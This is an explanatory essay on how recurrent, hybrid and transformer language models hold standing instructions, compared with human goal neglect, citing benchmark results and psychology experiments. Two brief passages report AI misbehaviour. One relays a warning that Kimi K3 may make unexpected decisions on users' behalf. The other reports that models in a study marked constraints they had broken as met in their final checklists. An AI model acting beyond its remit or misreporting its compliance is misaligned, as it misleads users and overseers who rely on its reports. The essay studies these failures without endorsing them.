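They scored each stage on two instruction-following tests. IFEval has roughly 500 short prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. IFBench has about 300 prompts with less familiar rules that a program can also check.

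| After training on | IFEval, Olmo 3 | IFEval, Olmo Hybrid | IFBench, Olmo 3 | IFBench, Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked reasoning | 77.9 | 80.4 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
| Direct answers | 81.7 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 29.0 |
| Preferences | 82.0 | 80.5 | 29.3 | 33.3 |

With this many prompts, chance alone would often produce differences of two or three points on IFEval and three or four on IFBench. The results are best read as a tie, perhaps with a slight edge for the hybrid on unfamiliar rules. The differences on other tests were much larger. After the last stage, the hybrid scored 13 points higher on AlpacaEval, in which another model judges the answers, and 13 points lower on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Merrill and colleagues think that training data adapted to the hybrid could help it catch up in reasoning.

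The hybrid's scores also depended on the software that ran it, dropping steeply unless the researchers turned off two speed optimisations. One of these caused little harm once they stored the recurrent state at 32-bit precision, so they suspect that rounding errors build up in the state from token to token. A released hybrid could therefore do badly on an instruction test because of how someone runs it.

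Neither test is a good measure of instruction maintenance. The rule usually comes a few sentences before the answer, which is rarely more than a few hundred words long. With a constant forget gate of 0.999, a recurrent trace would keep 74% of its strength over 300 tokens but only 0.7% over 5,000. A model with such a gate could do well on IFEval and still lose the French rule. The tests are equally easy for Olmo 3, because its attention windows cover the whole exchange and all its layers can attend to the rule directly.

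### Which tokens each design predicts better

Average scores can hide differences that matter for instruction following. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) gave the two Olmo models the same texts and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the actual next tokens.

The hybrid predicted most kinds of token better than Olmo 3. Its average advantage was 0.038 nats on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 nats on function words, such as "of" and "the". The advantage on content words means that it gave the right word about 4% more probability than Olmo 3. The advantage was larger for opening brackets than for closing ones, and it nearly vanished when the token completed a long sequence that had already appeared in the text.

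Li and Merrill also wrote three artificial tests, each with 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler between a cue and the token that depended on it.

- In the pronoun test, the text introduced a man and a woman with different roles, and the model later had to choose "he" or "she" for one of the roles. The hybrid was usually more accurate.
- In the entity test, the text gave two entities different attributes and later asked which entity had one of them. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at intermediate distances.
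- In the bracket test, the text opened a bracket or tag that the model later had to close. The transformer predicted the closing token better at every distance.

All these distances fit inside Olmo 3's windows, so the windows can't explain the hybrid's advantage in the first two tests. Li and Merrill hypothesize that recurrent layers help a model keep track of who and what a text is about.

The instruction "Answer only in French" seems closer to the first two tests than to the third. Each word of the answer depends on something the model read earlier, but the model has no earlier word to copy. A rule to end every reply with a set phrase is more like an open bracket. If these analogies hold, recurrent layers should help more with the language rule, and attention should help more with the closing phrase. That would fit the deletion experiments, in which the state controlled the language of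 the answer. However, Li and Merrill did not test instructions.

They also compared three smaller models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on the same data: a transformer, a hybrid, and a purely recurrent model that used only Gated DeltaNet layers. Late in training, the transformer and the purely recurrent model had about the same average prediction error. The recurrent model was better on content words that didn't complete a repeated sequence. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, it was 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse than both other models, so it gave the right token 10–18% less probability. Lindqvist and Orvieto found the same weakness in their recurrent models.

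### Kimi Linear and purely recurrent models

Kimi Linear allows a cleaner comparison than Olmo because its baseline uses full attention in every layer. Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi Linear outperforms this baseline while needing up to 75% less cache. They trained three models with 48 billion parameters on the same 1.4 trillion tokens and gave them the same instruction training. The baseline compresses its cache entries. The other two models are hybrids, one with Gated DeltaNet layers and one with Kimi Delta Attention.

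On long-context tests at 128,000 tokens, the Kimi hybrid averaged 54.5, the full-attention transformer 52.2 and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid 51.2. Whether a hybrid scored above or below the transformer therefore depended on its recurrent layer.

Zhang and colleagues did not include IFEval or IFBench. Their closest benchmark is LiveBench, which mixes instruction following with mathematics, coding and other tasks. The Kimi hybrid scored 45.2 on it and the full-attention model scored 45.7, but these overall scores don't measure instruction following separately.

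The chat model that Moonshot AI released, which trained on about four times as many tokens, scored 28% on IFBench. Opper's page *Kimi Linear 48B A3B Instruct* relays this result from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but it gives no score for the full-attention baseline. Comparing the 28% with Olmo Hybrid's 33.3 would not isolate the effect of the layers, because the two models also differ in size, data and training.

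There is even less evidence on purely recurrent chat models. Merrill and colleagues tested Falcon Mamba only in its base form, before instruction training. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about as many tokens as Olmo Hybrid, though on different data. Its RULER score fell from 68.2 at 4,000 tokens to 4.7 at 32,000, where Olmo Hybrid still scored 86. Neither Merrill and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues give IFEval or IFBench scores for a chat version of Falcon Mamba, RWKV-7 or any other purely recurrent model.

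### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax abandoned its hybrid design after building MiniMax-Text-01, a large model that combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. Sun recalls in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that this hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including MMLU and the long-text test LongBench. At a larger scale, it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where a model must combine several pieces of information in sequence.

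Sun, who led M2's pre-training, gives no figures for these deficits. The team devised tests that tracked them with less compute, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on those tests. They didn't know whether an even larger hybrid would still do so. For M2, MiniMax used full attention in all 62 layers.

Linear attention also had practical drawbacks that counted against it. It was more sensitive to rounding, and its software lacked good support for prefix caching, which lets a service process a shared opening, such as a system prompt, once and reuse the result. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka regards such problems as limits of current implementations, not of every efficient design.

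*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report, includes measurements of sliding-window attention, an alternative to full attention that has no recurrent state. MiniMax converted full-attention models into hybrids with sliding windows and continued training them on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, finding the most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
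| The same test, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| IFBench | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The design with sliding windows scored four points higher on IFBench, a short test, but 18 points lower on the long retrieval test. Anyone who chose between the two designs on IFBench alone would have picked the one with worse long-range memory.

Conversion may have put the sliding windows at a disadvantage. Sun's team found that the attention heads responsible for retrieval form early and that later training can hardly move them. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes sliding-window hybrids that matched or beat full attention once their heads could learn to give little or no attention to any token. Sun rules out the lack of this ability as the cause of MiniMax's problem.

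### Sparse attention and continued use of recurrence

By June 2026 MiniMax had moved away from full attention again, this time without returning to a recurrent state. Its M3 model uses sparse attention in 57 of 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). The model still caches every token, but for each new token, a small selector scores blocks of earlier tokens, and the layer applies ordinary attention only to the few blocks with the highest scores.

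MiniMax says it uses sparse attention because of the computation that long contexts require. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the method cuts attention computation per token by a factor of 28 at a context length of one million tokens. In a model with 109 billion parameters, it matched full attention on most benchmarks but still did worse at long-context retrieval.

A model with sparse attention can also miss an instruction that is still in its cache word for word, because the instruction can directly affect a new token only if the selector picks its block. A standing rule like "answer only in French" has no matching cue in the later text, so the selector would have to learn to pick it without one.

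Moonshot AI kept its recurrent layers. In July 2026 it announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that three of every four attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention. Moonshot acknowledges that these layers complicate prefix caching, and it contributed software to vLLM to handle this. Its own service reuses cached input more than 90% of the time in coding work, which answers at least one of Sun's practical objections.

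K3 doesn't settle the dispute over multi-hop reasoning, because Moonshot has no full-attention version of K3 to compare it with. MiniMax's deficits appeared with an older form of linear attention, and the Kimi Linear results suggest that the type of recurrent layer matters.

Factors other than architecture also affect how a released model treats instructions. Kimi warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf because it was trained on long, difficult tasks, and advises putting explicit limits in the system prompt.

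### Multi-turn tests

The Olmo Hybrid and Kimi Linear reports contain no matched multi-turn test of instruction following, so they provide no direct evidence on whether models with recurrent layers keep a rule through a conversation better or worse than equally trained transformers.

In τ²-Bench, the model acts as a customer-service agent that must follow a company's policy while it talks to a simulated customer. MiniMax used this multi-turn benchmark to compare matched models, but the alternative to full attention was sliding-window attention rather than a recurrent or state-space design. The sliding-window model scored five points higher than the full-attention model in retail and more than 11 points lower in telecom. The score records only whether the agent completed the task, so it doesn't show whether a failure came from forgetting the policy or misusing a tool.

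Kimi Linear reports results on MRCR, a test in which the model reads a long conversation with several similar requests and must reproduce the reply to a particular one. The Kimi hybrid scored 29.6 and the full-attention model scored 22.6. MRCR tests recall in response to an explicit question, so it doesn't show whether either model would follow a rule given earlier.

The Olmo models' weights are public, so outside researchers could run the missing test. They could place English documents between the French rule and the question, some shorter than Olmo 3's 4,096-token window and some longer. If Olmo 3 fell behind only with the longer documents, its windows would be the likely cause. If it also fell behind with the shorter ones, that would be better evidence that a recurrent state helps a model keep an instruction.

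## What goal neglect is in people

Some of the models described so far could reproduce an instruction they did not follow, which resembles goal neglect in people. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) write that the neglected requirement seems to slip the person's mind.

The first known cases were patients with damage to the frontal lobes. Baddeley and Duncan's *The central executive component of working memory*, an earlier report on the same research, describes patients whom the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked to raise a hand when a light came on. A patient might say "I must raise my hand!" and not move. Another patient was given scissors and string and asked not to cut yet, but began cutting at once and carried on while saying "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

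### The letter-monitoring task

Such cases were too rare and unpredictable for experiments, so Duncan's group designed a task that produces neglect more often. Thirteen pairs of letters or digits flash on a screen, one pair at a time, every 0.4 seconds. The two characters in each pair appear side by side, and the participant must repeat aloud only the letters on the side named at the start by "WATCH LEFT" or "WATCH RIGHT". After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears in the centre for 0.2 seconds. A plus means "watch the right side from now on" and a minus means "watch the left". On half of the trials, the participant has to switch sides.

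Baddeley and Duncan report that 15 of 90 adults aged 29 to 47 ignored the sign throughout the first block of 12 trials, and 14 of those 15 stayed on the side where they had started. Yet all 90 could say what the signs meant before and after the block. Papers marked PLUS and MINUS also lay on the matching sides of the table throughout.

Some of the 15 were able to switch sides. Before the second block, the experimenters asked everyone to repeat the rule, and asked half of the participants about their performance after every trial. Seven of the 15 then began to follow the sign and did the rest of the task correctly. In a group of 41 people aged 60 to 70, everyone who had neglected the sign eventually followed it after the experimenter pointed out their mistakes.

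Neglect was much more common after frontal damage. Five of seven patients with head injuries largely confined to the frontal lobes neglected the sign. Among healthy adults, neglect was associated with low scores on shape puzzles that measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The correlation was 0.38 in the group of 90 and 0.54 in the older group, where neglect's correlation with vocabulary was only 0.05. Duncan and colleagues concluded that general intelligence largely reflects the control functions of the frontal lobes. Seven patients and a set of correlations are weak evidence for so broad a claim, but later work confirmed the link between neglect and fluid intelligence.

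In one such study, *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012), Duncan, Schramm and colleagues gave 88 people two tasks with five rules each. They counted a rule as neglected if a person responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials that required it. This happened in 28% of cases, and in 65% of those the person could still recall the rule afterwards. The rest may have been ordinary forgetting. Overall performance on the rules correlated 0.57 with fluid intelligence, and leaving out forgotten rules did not change this. The ability to repeat strings of digits correlated 0.38 with fluid intelligence.

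### The number of rules and the demands of the moment

Neglect could occur because people have too much to do at once, or because they have too many rules to keep in mind. Duncan and colleagues separated these explanations in experiments published in 2008. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes one of these experiments. Participants saw two digits, each inside a coloured shape. They had to press a key on the side of the larger digit if the shapes matched in colour or form but not both, and do nothing otherwise.

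One group also learned to add any digits that appeared without shapes and say the total. The experimenters then told this group that no such digits would appear. Both groups did the same task, but the group with the extra rule showed much more neglect. Many people pressed a key when the shapes matched in both colour and form, although they could recall that they shouldn't. In the same series of experiments, making the task itself more demanding did not increase neglect.

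Duncan and colleagues proposed that people turn instructions into a "task model", a working representation of all the rules. The rules compete for limited space in it, and a weakly represented rule may fail to control behaviour even though the person remembers it.

Bhandari and Duncan found that how rules were grouped mattered more than how many there were. Their tasks had two parts, such as one about vehicles and one about books, and either part could have extra rules. They measured accuracy on trials where a small symbol called for an unusual response. With the same total number of rules, accuracy was 82.8% when the extra rules belonged to the same part of the task as that symbol's rule, and 92.4% when they belonged to the other part. Rules therefore seem to compete mainly with closely related rules. Participants had unlimited time to respond, so time pressure can't explain the errors.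 In one of the two experiments, however, 23 of 48 serious failures were not pure neglect, because people had misremembered the rule. The researchers left these out when they compared accuracy.

Other results support an effect of the number of rules but complicate the claim that momentary demands are irrelevant. In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, people missed more targets after learning four rules than after learning two, even though only one rule applied at a time. Biondo (2017), in *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure*, found that demands during the task sometimes increased neglect, apparently when they were closely tied to the event people had to respond to.

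A strong competing habit can also contribute to goal neglect. Carroll and Bright (2016), in *Involvement of Spearman's g in conceptualisation versus execution of complex tasks*, used a similar task in which people had to press a key when two shapes matched in colour or in form but not in both. Single matches were four times as common as double matches, so pressing a key became the dominant response to a match. When people had to withhold the key press on double matches, those with lower fluid intelligence tended to make more errors on them (a correlation of 0.56). When a double match instead required a spoken response as well as the key press, the correlation was zero.

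### Why "decay" is a doubtful name for neglect

In the letter-monitoring task, people who neglected the sign usually did so from the beginning, and those who had followed it once rarely failed again. If the rule had decayed, people would have followed it at first and then less and less. Failing from the beginning also distinguishes neglect from instruction drift, in which a model complies at first and then stops.

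Among people who failed badly, Bhandari and Duncan saw correct responses fall from about 40% on the first trials to almost zero over the next ten or so. As this happened, one particular wrong response became more and more common, and people became faster. They seem to have settled into a wrong routine while still remembering the rule, since many could state it at the end.

Decay also doesn't easily explain the effect of the extra rule in the 2008 experiment. The rule had no use in the task that followed, but it harmed performance by competing with other rules. Interference, or a failure to put a rule into effect, explains this better.

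Time may still contribute to some lapses. Biondo found that errors were more common, and came later, when people had a lot of practice and the critical event was rare. Biondo suggests that early neglect comes mainly from a faulty task model, while later neglect comes from failing to monitor for the event. An instruction that applies only once, after a long document, more closely resembles the later kind.

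### The activation model, in which goals do decay

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, treat a goal as an ordinary memory that fades unless a person uses it. Their model concerns goals that people set aside and resume later, such as finishing an email after a phone call. The most active goal in memory controls behaviour, and a goal's activation m is

m = ln(n/√T)

where n is how often the person has retrieved the goal and T is the time since they formed it. Quadrupling a goal's age lowers its activation as much as halving the number of retrievals. The ratio inside the logarithm falls as a power of time, so forgetting slows as a goal ages, unlike the exponential decay produced by a constant forget gate.

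Suppose a person forms one goal and retrieves it 20 times, then does the same with a second goal. If the first goal is 32 seconds old and the second is 2 seconds old, the first has less activation by ln √(32/2), or about 1.39, so the second controls behaviour. Random fluctuations in activation may occasionally bring the first goal back, but to resume it reliably, the person needs a cue that adds more than 1.39 to its activation.

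Interference matters as much as decay in this model. Old goals keep some activation, and a new goal must be more active than the strongest of them. Rehearsing a goal for longer helps now but makes it a stronger competitor later. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires many subgoals, Altmann and Trafton calculated that one to two seconds of rehearsal per goal was about right. People took about 2.4 seconds per goal when planning, which leaves some time to work out the next one. Altmann and Trafton acknowledge that this fit is rough.

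According to the model, a cue helps only if the person linked it to the goal before setting the goal aside. For example, someone whose phone rings can use the seconds before answering to note a cue that will still be there after the call. People resume a task faster after an eight-second warning than after an immediate interruption, although people who get no warning improve with practice.

People also take longer to resume a goal after a longer interruption. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found this for interruptions of up to a minute, and found a larger effect when the interruption was more demanding. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found the same two effects with a different puzzle. Time is not the only cause, since a demanding interruption leaves less opportunity to rehearse the goal. The delay measured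 in both studies is a much milder failure than ignoring a rule for a whole block of trials.

The activation model could also explain part of goal neglect. A question about a rule is a strong cue, so a person might answer it correctly even if the rule was too weak to control behaviour unprompted. A cue linked to several rules helps each one less, which could explain why related rules do the most harm. But this explanation depends more on weak cues and competition than on the passage of time.

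*A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the model to prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. Prospective memory is perhaps the closest human parallel to a language model answering in French, as instructed, after reading 5,000 tokens of English. Biondo compared prospective-memory failures with goal neglect but could not establish whether they reflect different abilities.

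### How prefrontal cortex may hold a goal

The prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, seems to help a goal prevail over habit. Miller and Cohen (2001) give the example of naming the ink colour when the word GREEN appears in red. Reading the word is the stronger habit, so the person has to select the weaker response to do the task. According to one account in *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, people do this by keeping the goal active so that it biases other processing, and habit takes over if the goal is inactive.

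The classic explanation of how a goal stays active is that neurons keep firing. In monkeys, some prefrontal neurons continue to fire after a cue disappears, until the animal can respond. Duncan and colleagues note that in people, sustained activity in frontal and parietal regions increases as new task instructions arrive. But brain scans are too slow to show whether individual neurons fire without a break.

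The brain must also protect a goal from distractions and still be able to replace it. Many models therefore include a gate that determines when new information can enter prefrontal cortex, and they usually place it in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The gates in an LSTM do a similar job. Brain scans show activity in the basal ganglia when people filter or update what they have in mind, which fits this idea but doesn't prove that a gate exists.

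Temporary changes in synapses, the connections between neurons, could preserve a goal without continuous firing. A burst of firing can strengthen a synapse for a second or so, and later input can revive the same pattern of activity. Supporters of this view point out that firing can look continuous when averaged over many trials, even if each trial has only short bursts. Researchers who think sustained firing preserves the goal reply that some neurons do fire throughout a delay, and that weak firing spread over many cells can be mistaken for silence.

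Recordings from single neurons also suggest that a goal does not have one fixed pattern of activity. Biondo describes experiments in which prefrontal activity reorganised as a task moved from the cue to the delay and then to the choice. The title of a study listed on the University of Oxford's *John Duncan* page refers to "cycles of goal silencing and reactivation" in primate frontal and parietal cortex. If goals do fall silent between uses, neglect might be a failure to reactivate an intact goal. This conjecture would fit cases where people can state a rule while ignoring it.

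### Signatures to look for in a model

The findings in people suggest six things to test for in a language model. A model could show some without the others, because decay and neglect appear to be different failures.

1. Loss with delay: compliance falls as the text between the rule and the answer gets longer, even if that text is repetitive and contains nothing that competes with the rule. The activation model predicts this for goals that people set aside.
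2. Loss with interference: text that contains rival goals or similar rules reduces compliance more than neutral text of the same length.
3. Loss with the number of rules: compliance with "answer only in French" falls when the prompt adds other rules, including rules that it then declares irrelevant. The comparison prompt should have the same length, so that delay can't explain the result.
4. Stating without acting: the model can say what the rule is but breaks it. Testers should ask about the rule in a separate copy of the conversation, because the question is itself a reminder.
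5. Recovery after a reminder: a hint such as "remember your instructions" restores compliance. Repeating "answer only in French" is a weaker test, because it would also help a model that had lost the rule completely.
6. Goal-guided selection of what to store: a rule given before a document improves later recall of the material it makes relevant, compared with the same rule given afterwards. In pilot tests of the letter-monitoring task, even people who ignored the plus or minus sign repeated letters from the correct starting side and left out the digits.

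## Whether fixed-state models lose goals the way people do

The argument that recurrent models are the more human design is mainly about how they store text. Neither people nor models with a fixed-size state can keep every word of a long document, so both retain only part of the text as it arrives. In both, similar items interfere with each other. Falcon Mamba also recalls the beginning and end of a list best, as people do.

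But a person who neglects a rule can still recite it, while a purely recurrent model that has lost the rule from its state cannot. A transformer keeps the wording in its cache, so its failures to follow a rule may resemble human ones more closely than a recurrent model's do, even if it stores the rule in a less human way. The table gives the results so far for the six signatures of goal loss in people.

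| Signature | Recurrent models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with delay | Yes for recall; no test found for instructions | Compliance falls over long conversations, which also contain competing text |
| Loss with interference | Yes for recall; no test found for instructions | Yes, both for goals and for similar items in a memory task |
| Loss with the number of rules | No test found | Yes for rules that all apply; no test found for irrelevant rules |
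| Stating without acting | No test found, except in hybrids with one store deleted | Yes, in many models |
| Recovery after a reminder | A second reading improves recall; no test found for instructions | Yes for some models and rules |
| Goal-guided selection of what to store | Rare after ordinary training, but some models can learn it | Little need for it, though a small transformer learned a version |

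### Delay and the shape of forgetting

Human forgetting slows down with time. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) cites evidence that the number of items people recall falls as a power of the time elapsed. Transformers look more human than Mamba by this measure. Xiang found that a prompt's influence on transformers also fell as a power of distance, while Wang and colleagues found roughly exponential fading in Mamba.

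I wouldn't give this much weight, because a mixture of exponentials can look like a power law. Suppose four recurrent heads store a rule at strengths of 32, 10, 3.2 and 1, with constant gates of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. Their combined strength falls by about 70% between 10 and 100 tokens, and by about the same proportion between 100 and 1,000. Trained models do mix fast and slow channels, so the shape of the curve depends on which channels store the rule.

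Exact recall separates people from transformers more clearly. Vaidya and colleagues showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words, one word at a time, and repeated each passage up to three times without a break. Participants occasionally had to guess the next word. On the first showing of one passage, people and the transformer GPT-2 largely got the same words right, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second showing and 0.05 on the third, as people improved gradually while GPT-2 was almost perfect after a single reading. The researchers also made the attention heads in one layer weight recent text more heavily, by an amount that followed a power law. This brought GPT-2's predictions closer to people's, even on passages that had not been used to fit the weighting.

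Recurrent models might match people better on this test than transformers do, because their exact recall is weaker. But Vaidya and colleagues tested only GPT-2, and their task measures memory for exact wording, which a model hardly needs in order to follow a rule like "answer only in French".

### Interference without a limited store

In the N-back task, people see a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. They do worse as N grows, and most of their false alarms are on lures, letters that match one at a nearby but wrong position. Transformers make the same mistakes even though their cache holds the whole sequence, so these mistakes don't by themselves show that memory storage is limited.

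In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave the task to 15 transformers with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. With N = 2, the median model wrongly accepted 79% of lures one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. The median sensitivity score, which is zero at chance, fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6.

These errors could occur because the model attends to the wrong letter, or because it attends to the right one but the content of other letters distorts its decision. Gong's results favour the second explanation. When models missed a true match, their most important attention heads had attended elsewhere in only 7–16% of cases. With lures, the heads did attend to the lure, as expected of heads that search for a matching letter. Yet at N = 2, a simple classifier using the model's internal numbers could tell lures from true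 matches almost perfectly, while the model's own answers barely distinguished them. The model therefore had information about where the matching letter was, but that information had little effect on its answers.

Experiments that changed the models' internal computations supported the same conclusion. Sharpening the attention of the main heads raised the median sensitivity score by only 0.05, while removing half of the information about which letters stood at the other positions raised it by 0.60. For the largest model at N = 3, this removal raised the score from 1.60 to 3.38. It is not a practical remedy, because the researcher has to know the correct letter in advance.

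The n-back task tests the ability to compare items rather than to follow a standing rule, but the failure resembles goal neglect, which Duncan and colleagues explain as competition between remembered rules. The failure also shows that interference errors are poor evidence of limited storage capacity.

Gong did not test recurrent models. They should also mistake lures for matches, but partly for a different reason, since their state has to store the order of the letters as well as their identity. With a constant forget gate, the strength of a letter's trace roughly indicates its age. At a gate of 0.9, however, a letter two places back keeps 81% of its strength and a letter three places back keeps 73%, so the two are easy to confuse. If a classifier could not tell lures from matches by reading the state, the problem would be in how the model stores the letters, not in how it uses what it has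 stored.

### The number of rules

Mittal gave transformers one, two, three or five formatting rules at once. The share of replies that satisfied every rule fell sharply as the rules accumulated. This would happen even if the rules did not compete. A model that follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, satisfies all five only 59% of the time. To show competition, an experiment has to measure compliance with one rule while varying the number of others.

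All of Mittal's rules also applied to the reply. In people, an extra rule hurt performance even after the experimenters had said it would never apply. No test found so far has tried this with either kind of model, although a prompt that adds several rules and then cancels them would be enough.

The delta rule gives some reason to expect the human pattern, in which rules interfere mainly with closely related rules. Related rules probably have similar keys, so a new rule would weaken a related old rule more than an unrelated one. But similar keys also compete for weight in full attention, so transformers could show this pattern too.

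### Stating a rule without following it

To show goal neglect, a model must break a rule that it can still state. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested for this in seven models, none of which is known to be recurrent. Each model received a research brief with five to eight firm constraints, such as a limit on resources, and wrote a proposal. Over six turns, the user then pushed for changes with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, the model had to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation.

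The restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, but the proposals were much less faithful, by an amount that depended on the judge. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged them, the models restated the constraints correctly but stretched or broke at least one in anywhere from 7.9% of conversations (GPT-5.4) to 93.4% (Llama-3.3-70B). When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the failures Claude Opus counted were stretches. Human raters found an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure, so clear violations did occur, but less often than the judges' overall failure rates suggest.

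Forgetting can't explain these failures, because the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. Kruthof also scored two models turn by turn, and the results don't suggest gradual decay. GPT-5.4 hardly changed, while Gemini Flash-Lite's compliance fell mostly at the second turn and then levelled off. The models also didn't seem to detect their lapses. When a constraint they had stretched or broken appeared in their final checklist, they marked it as met in 223 of 229 cases and never flagged it as a problem.

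The user kept asking for things that conflicted with the constraints, so a model might have been giving priority to the latest request. Nobody asked the people in the letter-monitoring task to do anything that conflicted with the plus or minus sign. The cello dialogues described earlier are closer to human neglect, because nothing in them conflicted with the reminder.

Training can also produce the reverse pattern. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to avoid certain ingredients raised their compliance from 4% to 90%, while their score for listing their constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. These models held the rule in their weights, but a rule held in a recurrent state may behave similarly. With only their state, Afendulev and colleagues' hybrids could often follow a language rule but could not look anything up. A fixed-size state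 might therefore be more likely to lose a rule's wording than the habit of following it.

### Added work and reminders

Mittal's experiments come closest to testing how well transformers follow instructions while doing other tasks. None of the three models tested is known to be recurrent. They followed 86–89% of the formatting rules when the prompt contained only the writing task, and 67–72% when it also contained five arithmetic problems. Across all the added tasks, Mittal reports drops of 2–21%. When the prompt included the same five problems but also a prominent heading and a closing reminder, the models followed 93–100% of the rules.

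The improvement can't be attributed to the reminder alone, because the prompts that included it left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do. This may be why compliance was often higher than when the models had no added work.

The rules also seemed to affect the arithmetic. One model, o4-mini, solved 93.3% of single problems with no formatting rule, but only 26.7% of the problems in sets of three when the prompt included a rule and a reminder. Its score was higher on sets of five, at 53.7%, which is hard to explain by load alone. The experiment had no control in which the models solved sets of problems without a rule.

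In people, goal neglect depends more clearly on the number of rules than on the difficulty of the task at hand. The drop in performance when work is added is therefore closer to an ordinary failure of prospective memory than to goal neglect.

Kruthof's results suggest that reminders don't always help. In one version of the experiment, the model had to review the brief after the second and fourth turns. The share of conversations in which the model restated constraints but did not keep to them fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. In Duncan's older group, by contrast, pointing out mistakes eventually worked for everyone.

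The closest evidence for recurrent models is that reading a prompt twice improved recall, but the second reading also resupplies anything the model had lost. Suppose a purely recurrent model is told to answer in French and slips into another language. If it returns to French after a hint that doesn't mention the rule, its state must still have held the rule.

### Letting a goal decide what to store

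In experiments cited by Park and Yang, people recalled items better when they were then told to remember them and worse when told to forget them. Pretrained recurrent models mostly failed to make this distinction, and the largest RWKV-7 treated "ignore" much like "remember". This is the weakest part of the case for recurrent models, because their gates are supposed to select what to keep.

Some fixed-state models can learn to use cues, but not easily. When Park and Yang trained small models from scratch, Gated DeltaNet learned to do so only if it trained for three times as long or had first trained on shorter lists. DeltaNet learned in two of three runs. The transformer Pythia hardly benefited from cues either, at least after ordinary pretraining.

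A transformer can develop something like the brain's gates without having them built in. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers on a task that researchers use to study gating in working memory. The model had to track two memory slots, each holding one symbol. At each step it received a slot, a new symbol and the instruction "store" or "ignore". It had to output whether the new symbol matched the one in the slot and then, if the instruction was "store", treat the new symbol as the slot's content from then on.

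In models of the brain, an input gate controls what enters working memory and an output gate controls which stored item guides the response. In the transformer, the keys came to act as the input gate and the queries as the output gate. In the second layer, items marked "store" received 86.8% of the attention and items marked "ignore" received 0.4%. When the researchers changed only an item's keys from "store" to "ignore", attention moved away from that item every time. Changing the slot named in the query moved attention to the other slot's content.

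Models don't always learn this solution. Of 20 further models with different random starting weights, five got every test answer right, and those tended to show the gating pattern. The other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%, but many of them failed the gating tests and had apparently learned some other method.

The transformer's version of an input gate also differs from a real one, since the ignored item stays in the cache and its key keeps later queries from attending to it. A recurrent model with a closed gate never stores the item, which is closer to the brain models. Even so, Traylor and colleagues' transformers learned to gate without built-in gates, while most pretrained recurrent models have gates but don't use them to serve a goal. Training on a task that rewards selection seems to matter more than having built-in gates.

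### Synapses, brain responses and reading times

Irie and Gershman offer a biological argument for recurrent models, comparing the state matrix to a set of synapses whose strengths change within seconds. Adding a key and value to the matrix resembles Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides are active together. Forgetting by a fixed factor resembles the natural decay of synaptic changes, and Mamba-2's input-dependent gate resembles the way neural activity affects the rate of that decay. As a biological counterpart to the delta rule, they suggest a calcium threshold below which a synapse weakens instead of strengthening.

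They call this account speculative and also cite proposals for how the brain might carry out something like a transformer's attention. The analogy fits the theory that temporary synaptic changes preserve a goal while neurons aren't firing. But the analogy concerns the storage medium, and two systems with similar storage can still fail to follow a rule for different reasons.

Recurrent models have modest support as models of human reading. In *Revenge of the Fallen?*, Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024) compared Mamba and RWKV with Pythia transformers of similar size trained on the same text. They tested how well each model's predictions matched the N400, an electrical brain response that is larger for unexpected words. A recurrent model gave the best match on all six N400 datasets, but no difference between architectures was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Results for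 reading times were mixed, and Mamba matched two eye-tracking datasets significantly worse than Pythia did.

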